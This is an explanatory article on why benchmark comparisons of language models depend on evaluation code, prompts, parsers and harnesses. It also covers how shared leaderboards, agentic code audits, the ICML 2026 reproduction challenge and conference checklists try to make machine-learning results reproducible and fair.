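Comparisons of language models depend even more on the evaluation code, because it has to turn the model's text or probabilities into a score. LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to different evaluation code.

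Evaluators commonly use one of two formats to ask a language model multiple-choice questions. In the *multiple-choice format*, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the *cloze format*, the prompt leaves out the list, and the evaluator puts each answer after the question and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Weak models often can't handle the letters but do reasonably well in the cloze format. For example, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on a set of easy science questions in the cloze format but 26.5% with lettered options, which is about what guessing gives.

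In the cloze format, evaluators must also choose how to score answers, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. They can compare the log-probability $\ln P(a\mid q)$ of each answer $a$ to question $q$ directly, divide it by the number of characters in the answer, or subtract the log-probability of the same answer without the question. Suppose a model assigns "iron" a log-probability of −4.0 and "quartz" −4.8. "Iron" has the higher log-probability, but "quartz" scores higher per character (−0.8 against −1.0).

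Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. These are the accuracies of two models in two of their sources:

| Source | Format | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | cloze | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 model card | multiple choice | 67.6 | 78.6 |

The models are either practically equal or 11 points apart. A researcher who copied the older model's score from the leaderboard and the newer one's from the model card would report a lead of 19 points.

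When a model writes out its answer, the evaluator must find it in the text. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer 1,319 school mathematics problems once and scored the same saved responses with three rules. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.4%, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.9%, and searching for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because that rule often picked up an intermediate result. Length limits can lower scores even more. In a separate test on the same problems, accuracy was 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 51.6% with a limit of 256, which cut off more than half of the answers.

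Such differences also change rankings. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, first with each benchmark's own procedure and then with one standard procedure. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. One benchmark cut off output at the first line break, before Qwen3.6 had finished reasoning. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

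An AI agent's score also depends on the program around the model, which supplies the tools and determines when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro with one program and 55.4% with another.

Copied scores can be accurate. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, developers' scores on the science test GPQA-Diamond match those of independent runs, even though evaluation libraries use different prompts for it. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared its own runs of four other models with 18 published scores and found a median difference of about two points. But two of the scores differed by around 13 points, and a reader could not have identified those two from the original papers.

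### What shared evaluation code fixes

The most widely used shared code is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, which Biderman and colleagues maintain. It fixes the prompt, the examples shown to the model, the scoring and the metric for each test, so another team can repeat an evaluation knowing little more than the test's name and the version of lm-eval. It also saves each model's outputs, so others can look for answers that the scoring rule missed. OLMES adds written reasons for each choice. It uses multiple choice for stronger models and the cloze format for models that can't handle multiple choice.

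Identical code does not guarantee a fair comparison. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) says that lm-eval's chat format for one test is outdated for modern models, each of which has learned its own instruction format. Similarly, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) says that its developers used private code because public parsers may miss correct answers with unusual formatting. They may be right, but outsiders can't check whether a private parser favors one model over another. A better solution would be to publish the parser and score every model with it.

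### The costs of a shared benchmark

Maintaining a leaderboard takes a lot of work and computing time and brings little credit. TabArena's first round would have taken about 15 years if its jobs had been run one after another, and somebody has to repeat part of it after every correction. Moreau sums up the state of research software with "Every PhD creates a package; every post-doc abandons one". The people willing to do the work often have their own methods among those being compared. TabArena's maintainers include developers of RealMLP and TabPFNv2, and several of the maintainers also work on RelArena.

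Leaderboards cover a narrow range of tasks partly because their maintainers exclude poor datasets. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and rejected all but 51, mostly because they were duplicates, did not represent a real prediction problem or were unsuitable for random splits. Only 9 of the 72 datasets in a popular OpenML collection met their criteria. The 51 they kept are probably better evidence, but they don't show how methods perform on data that change over time or on tables with fewer than 500 training examples.

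*Shared errors* affect every paper that relies on the benchmark, as with the root-cause benchmark whose runner loaded the wrong table, but they need not affect every method equally. Users of the Hugging Face leaderboard for language models traced suspiciously low scores to the way lm-eval split text into tokens. According to a discussion on Hugging Face, this fault put only LLaMA models at a disadvantage. Batzner and colleagues found that the official records of HELM, Stanford's shared evaluation code, contain empty answers from the model Pythia on one reasoning test, all marked wrong. When they ran the model themselves, it produced answers, a few of them correct. People could find both faults because the code or the outputs were public, and one correction can repair all the affected rows.

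*Methods shaped to fit the benchmark* are harder to deal with. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the format of the Hugging Face leaderboard, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of lm-eval. Hugging Face eventually replaced the leaderboard's tests. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the old tests had become too easy and that some models had apparently been trained on the questions.

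The rules for using a benchmark can also encourage weak claims. TabArena has a version that takes less compute, with one outer split per dataset, and Erickson and colleagues would consider a new model worth publishing if it beats the others on at least one dataset. Suppose a new model is as good as the 16 existing ones, and luck alone decides which model wins each dataset. It would win 51/17 = 3 of the 51 datasets on average, and its chance of winning at least one would be $1-(16/17)^{51}$, or about 95%.

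## Records, audits and independent reproductions

Maintained leaderboards cover only a few kinds of problem. Most comparisons appear in a single paper, and readers can check them only if the researchers release more than the results table. In 2026, several teams used AI agents to find out how often researchers release more, and how often other people can then get the same results.

### What a comparison has to release

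Suppose the group with the animal photographs publishes a full record of its comparison, in which the established classifier scored 94.0% and the new one 95.0%. The record needs an entry for every row of the results table, including the baselines. An invented one might look like this:

| Item | Established classifier | New classifier | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | `old.py`, version 1.3 | `new.py`, version 1.3 | whether both share data handling and scoring, and whether the baseline has a bug |
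| Data | version 2, `split.csv` | same | whether test photographs also appear in the training data |
| Search space | learning rate 0.0001 to 0.001 | learning rate 0.0001 to 0.1, weight decay 0 to 0.1 | whether the best value lies at the edge of the range |
| Trials | 3 (validation 91.8, 93.0, 94.1) | 48, in `trials.csv` | how much tuning each method received |
| Selection rule | best validation score, last checkpoint | best validation score, best checkpoint | whether the rules match and avoid the test data |
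| Seeds | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | whether a rerun starts in the same way |
| Test score per seed | 93.8, 94.3, 93.9 | 95.1, 94.8, 95.1 | the average and the spread |
| Software | `versions.txt` | same | whether a newer library changes the result |
| Hardware | one GPU, 2 hours per run | one GPU, 5 hours per run | what a rerun costs |

The three validation scores are in order of increasing learning rate. With cross-validation, the record would also list each fold's score and chosen configuration.

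Anyone who reruns this code should get about 94.0% and 95.0% again, but the rerun repeats the choices that make the comparison unfair. The established classifier had three trials, and its validation accuracy was still rising at the highest learning rate in its range. The new classifier had 48 trials over a much wider range and could also keep its best checkpoint. Its tuning took 240 hours, compared with 6 for the established classifier.

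The file of trials allows a more useful check without any new training. With the formula of Dodge and colleagues, a reader can estimate how well the new classifier would have done after 3 trials instead of 48. If the estimate were a validation accuracy of 94.2%, nearly all of the classifier's lead would come from the longer search. However, nobody outside the group can tell whether `trials.csv` lists every trial, or whether the group tried other seeds and left them out.

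A record also has to start early enough to show where the reported numbers came from. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, point out that a script may recreate a table just by reading numbers that the researchers saved earlier. Running such a script shows only that the table matches the saved file.

*What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from one psychology journal. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the final analysis data, but 28.4% when they started from the raw data. The hard part was reconstructing how the original researchers had cleaned the data, excluded cases and built their variables. In machine learning, the corresponding steps are preprocessing,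 splitting, tuning and training, and most of the unfairness in earlier examples arose in those steps.

### Why the same seed can give a different score

Even a complete record may not let a reader obtain exactly the same numbers, because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits after every addition. The order of the additions then changes the result:

$$(100+0.4)+0.4\to100+0.4\to100,\qquad 100+(0.4+0.4)\to100+0.8\to101$$

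Real processors keep more digits, but the same thing happens in later digits. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units and may add their partial results in whatever order they finish. That order can change from run to run, and setting a seed does not control it. A different processor or library version may also use a different algorithm for the same calculation.

The first discrepancy is tiny, but training amplifies it because each weight update starts from the result of the previous one. After thousands of steps, two runs can end up with noticeably different models. This is why the tiny weight change that Summers and Dinneen tested could have a substantial effect.

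Fixing a seed can also fail to make a run repeatable for more ordinary reasons. A program often has several random number generators, such as one for shuffling the data and another for setting the network's starting weights, and the researcher may have fixed only one. Adding a line that displays a random photograph before training changes every later draw from the generator it uses. Most libraries have a deterministic mode that fixes the order of calculations, which can otherwise vary between runs. This mode can slow training, and it guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software.

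Readers should judge a rerun against the spread between seeds. In the sample record, the established classifier's three scores lie between 93.8 and 94.3. A rerun that scores 93.7 is therefore no cause for concern, while one that scores 92.5 needs an explanation.

### Auditing code by reading it

Records as complete as the one in the invented example seem to be rare. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 empirical papers at random from the main track of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. They built an AI system called AuditOwl, which reads a paper and its code, looks for the code behind each result, and tries to refute its own findings before reporting them.

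Of the 100 papers, 87 came with code. AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of papers. It flagged 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium in severity. Most involved incomplete code or a mismatch between the paper's description and its code. Others were bugs or serious methodological faults.

Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the findings, taken from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10.0% to be either incorrect or trivial. If the same rates hold for the rest, about 550 of the 609 discrepancies are real and not trivial.

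The human check doesn't cover what AuditOwl missed. AuditOwl may have overlooked many problems, and it may also have failed to find code that was there, in which case the 8% figure is too low. According to the lecture slides *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, the best system on SciCoQA, a collection of 92 real discrepancies between papers and code, found only 46.7% of them. A missing script also prevents outsiders from checking a published number, but it doesn't make the number wrong.

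*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures which problems agents miss when they check a paper's code. People who can't get published code to work often report the problem on GitHub, where most researchers release code. Li and colleagues collected 7,553 such reports about 1,149 papers from three conferences. They gave an agent the paper and the code as it stood before any fix, hid the reports, and asked for a ranked list of likely problems. The agent could read the code but not run it. A language model then compared the first ten items on the list with the hidden reports.

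The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, did as follows on 280 papers from ICLR 2026:

| | Same problem | Same or related problem |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one report matched | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Individual reports matched | 25.4% | 58.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the most favorable of these figures, about 90%. A "related" problem can be a different fault in the same evaluation code, so finding one can help a reviewer locate the actual fault but doesn't identify it. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings.

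The low rate of false alarms, at most 3.5% for any agent, needs similar caution because it covers only one kind of false alarm. Li and colleagues ran the agents on repaired code and counted how often they still reported the old fault. More convincingly, they examined 89 cases in which the agent's top finding did not match the only report about that paper, and found concrete evidence for a plausible problem in every case.

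In more than half of the reports in *ReproRepo*, the code runs without an error but its configuration or files differ from those the paper describes. The root-cause benchmark whose runner read the wrong table had this kind of fault. Agents found these faults most reliably. They did worse on crashes late in a run and on code that finishes but produces the wrong numbers, because these faults often show up only when somebody runs the experiment. Giving the agent the paper as well as the code raised the share of papers for which it named the exact problem from 50.7% to 59.7%.

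### Running the experiments again

Reading a paper and its code cost $1.26 on average with GPT-5.5, but running the experiments can cost thousands of times as much. ICML 2026, another leading conference, picked 168 of its 23,918 submissions for talks. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168. It completed reruns for 105 of them, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026). SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper at public cloud prices, over $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

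Only 8 of the 105 reruns reproduced more than 80% of a paper's claims, and 34 reproduced more than 40%. The median rerun reproduced 28 to 30% of the claims, depending on how many checkable claims SAI required a paper to have. When SAI left out experiments it had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42 and 50%. A good part of the shortfall therefore comes from the limits of the reruns, not from errors in the papers. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the experiments that used them.

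Some of the failures directly affect whether a comparison is fair. One paper reported that its method trains only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but 6.31% were trained in the released checkpoint. Methods of this type are judged on how few parameters they train, so a reader would have compared this one with the wrong alternatives.

A much larger effort ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, a site for discussing papers, invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce ICML 2026 papers for prizes. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required a public logbook with a page for each major claim. Much like the record above, the logbook had to contain the commands, configuration, hardware, results and scale relative to the original. An automated judge then gave each claim a verdict. A full reproduction or a full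 refutation earned two points, and a small-scale ("toy") reproduction earned one (Hugging Face, 2026).

Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
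| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

These groups overlap and don't separate good papers from bad. A paper enters the first group if at least one of its claims holds up, however minor. Many cases were inconclusive because materials were missing or the tests were too small.

The effort found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function in the code that differed from the one in the paper, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length. Several research teams have confirmed results and begun corrections. But some of the supposed refutations were themselves wrong. Dong and colleagues recount that the organisers withdrew one after finding that it was based on comparing running times in different units.

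Conflicts between teams' findings cast doubt on the automatic verdicts. A language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. In a forum reply to ProCreations, who finished second, an unnamed user recalculated the results from the public files and found that the model had marked 405 claims as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One such claim was that a mathematical result holds for parameter values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested the value 2/3 and found a counterexample. Another participant tested four smaller values, explained away a near miss at 0.66 as slow convergence, and got the verdict "verified".

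The user thought the judge had graded each logbook correctly on the evidence it contained. That is fair, but it means a verdict applies to a logbook and not to the paper. Other participants had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations falsified. Counting the verdicts on each side wouldn't resolve such conflicts, since one valid counterexample outweighs any number of tests that avoid the value where the claim fails.

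The scoring also rewarded quantity. The top two participants had 363 and 352 logbooks, or about 19 papers a day each, which leaves a person little time to think about each one. The organisers planned to check the winners' logbooks themselves, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

A scaled-down reproduction can fail to test the paper's method at all. One paper proposed a way for language models to process long texts in segments. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, instead had Claude Haiku 4.5 solve ten mathematics problems twice each, and expected two toy-scale points for it. The experiment could neither support nor refute the paper's method.

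The rules even let participants replace a paper's language model with a similar open one and still earn full points, provided the model was not itself the paper's contribution. A result that holds with the substitute is probably more robust than the paper showed, but a failure may come from the substitute. Participants mostly checked claims as the papers stated them, so a claim to beat a baseline could count as fully reproduced even if the baseline was under-tuned.

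### Checklists that somebody checks

Conferences have tried to prevent such problems before publication. NeurIPS asks researchers to fill in a checklist about their experimental procedures and computing resources. Some reviewers have said that the answers helped them. However, a completed checklist does not by itself show that the answers are accurate, and Iversen and colleagues note that hardly anyone compares them with the code.

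An AI assistant for the NeurIPS checklist compares the checklist answers with the manuscript but does not run any code. In a test described by Dong and colleagues, the assistant's assessments became more favourable when the explanations in the checklist were rewritten, even though the manuscripts had not changed.

Dong and colleagues tried a stricter system at the 2026 STAI-X conference. For every figure and table with experimental results, researchers stated the command that produces it, the expected output and its tolerance, the running time, and whether others can reproduce all, part or none of it. An AI agent then inspected the code and ran it where possible. Human reviewers decided which problems to raise, and a paper could not appear in the proceedings until the researchers had resolved them.

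Suppose a paper reports root mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, with a tolerance of 0.001, but its code prints 0.64 and 0.36. The differences far exceed the tolerance, so the agent can rule out rounding. The printed values are the squares of the published ones, so the code evidently omits the square root.

The conference had 36 papers with 133 such results. The agent's first check succeeded for 48 results and failed for 85. In 68 of the failures, there was no reason to ask the researchers for anything. For instance, data may be private, or an experiment may take too long for the audit. Three of the successful checks still called for an explanation or a repair. The share of code that runs is therefore a poor measure of how many papers have problems.

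The reviewers raised 20 issues, including missing implementations and differences between paper and code, across ten papers, and closed all 20 after the researchers responded. This is better evidence than most checklists have, because it documents specific faults that people fixed or explained before publication. Some results still lacked a full reproduction when the issues were closed.

Dong and colleagues also repeated the audit of those ten papers with blank checklists. The researchers' answers affected which code the agent inspected and what it asked for. That is useful if the answers are honest, but it also lets researchers steer the agent away from a weak part of their work. The entries for each result cover commands, data and running time, but not how many configurations were tried for each method, so an under-tuned baseline could pass even if every answer were true.

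### Publishing reproductions and refutations

Checks after publication depend on people willing to do them, and those people have had few places to publish their findings. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, is an official NeurIPS track for its ninth edition in 2026. It accepted 16 papers and gave its best-paper award to the AuditOwl study.

Every paper had to pass review at a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, before the track's committee considered it. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, this lets researchers first improve their work with expert feedback. The track welcomes reproductions whether they confirm a result, confirm part of it or contradict it. A venue that accepted only failed reproductions would give a distorted picture of the literature.

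These papers get much closer scrutiny than the automated verdicts of the ICML effort, but there are very few of them. Four of the 16 cover just two original papers. Two teams separately studied a method for interpreting a type of neural network, and two studied FACTER, a method for making recommendations fairer, although the FACTER teams share a co-author and so aren't fully independent. Expert review is a good reason to trust the individual studies, but it isn't evidence that the track changes what people believe about the originals. The min-p case is discouraging here because the revised paper kept its main claim.

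*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) proposes a dedicated place for challenges to published work. It argues that flawed papers do the most damage when conferences honour them, because other researchers then waste time building on them and learn that exaggeration is rewarded. It cites a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022 and that other researchers later contested.

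The original min-p paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission at ICLR 2025, according to *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (Schaeffer, 2026), so reviewers had not caught the problem with its comparisons. Rerunning the experiments probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because the dispute is about which temperatures and how many settings to compare.

However, a track for refutations could make critics more biased, because they could publish there only if they found a fault. The mistaken refutation with mismatched units shows that honest critics can also be wrong. A conference could limit both risks by requiring critics to release the same record as everyone else and by inviting the original researchers to reply before publication.
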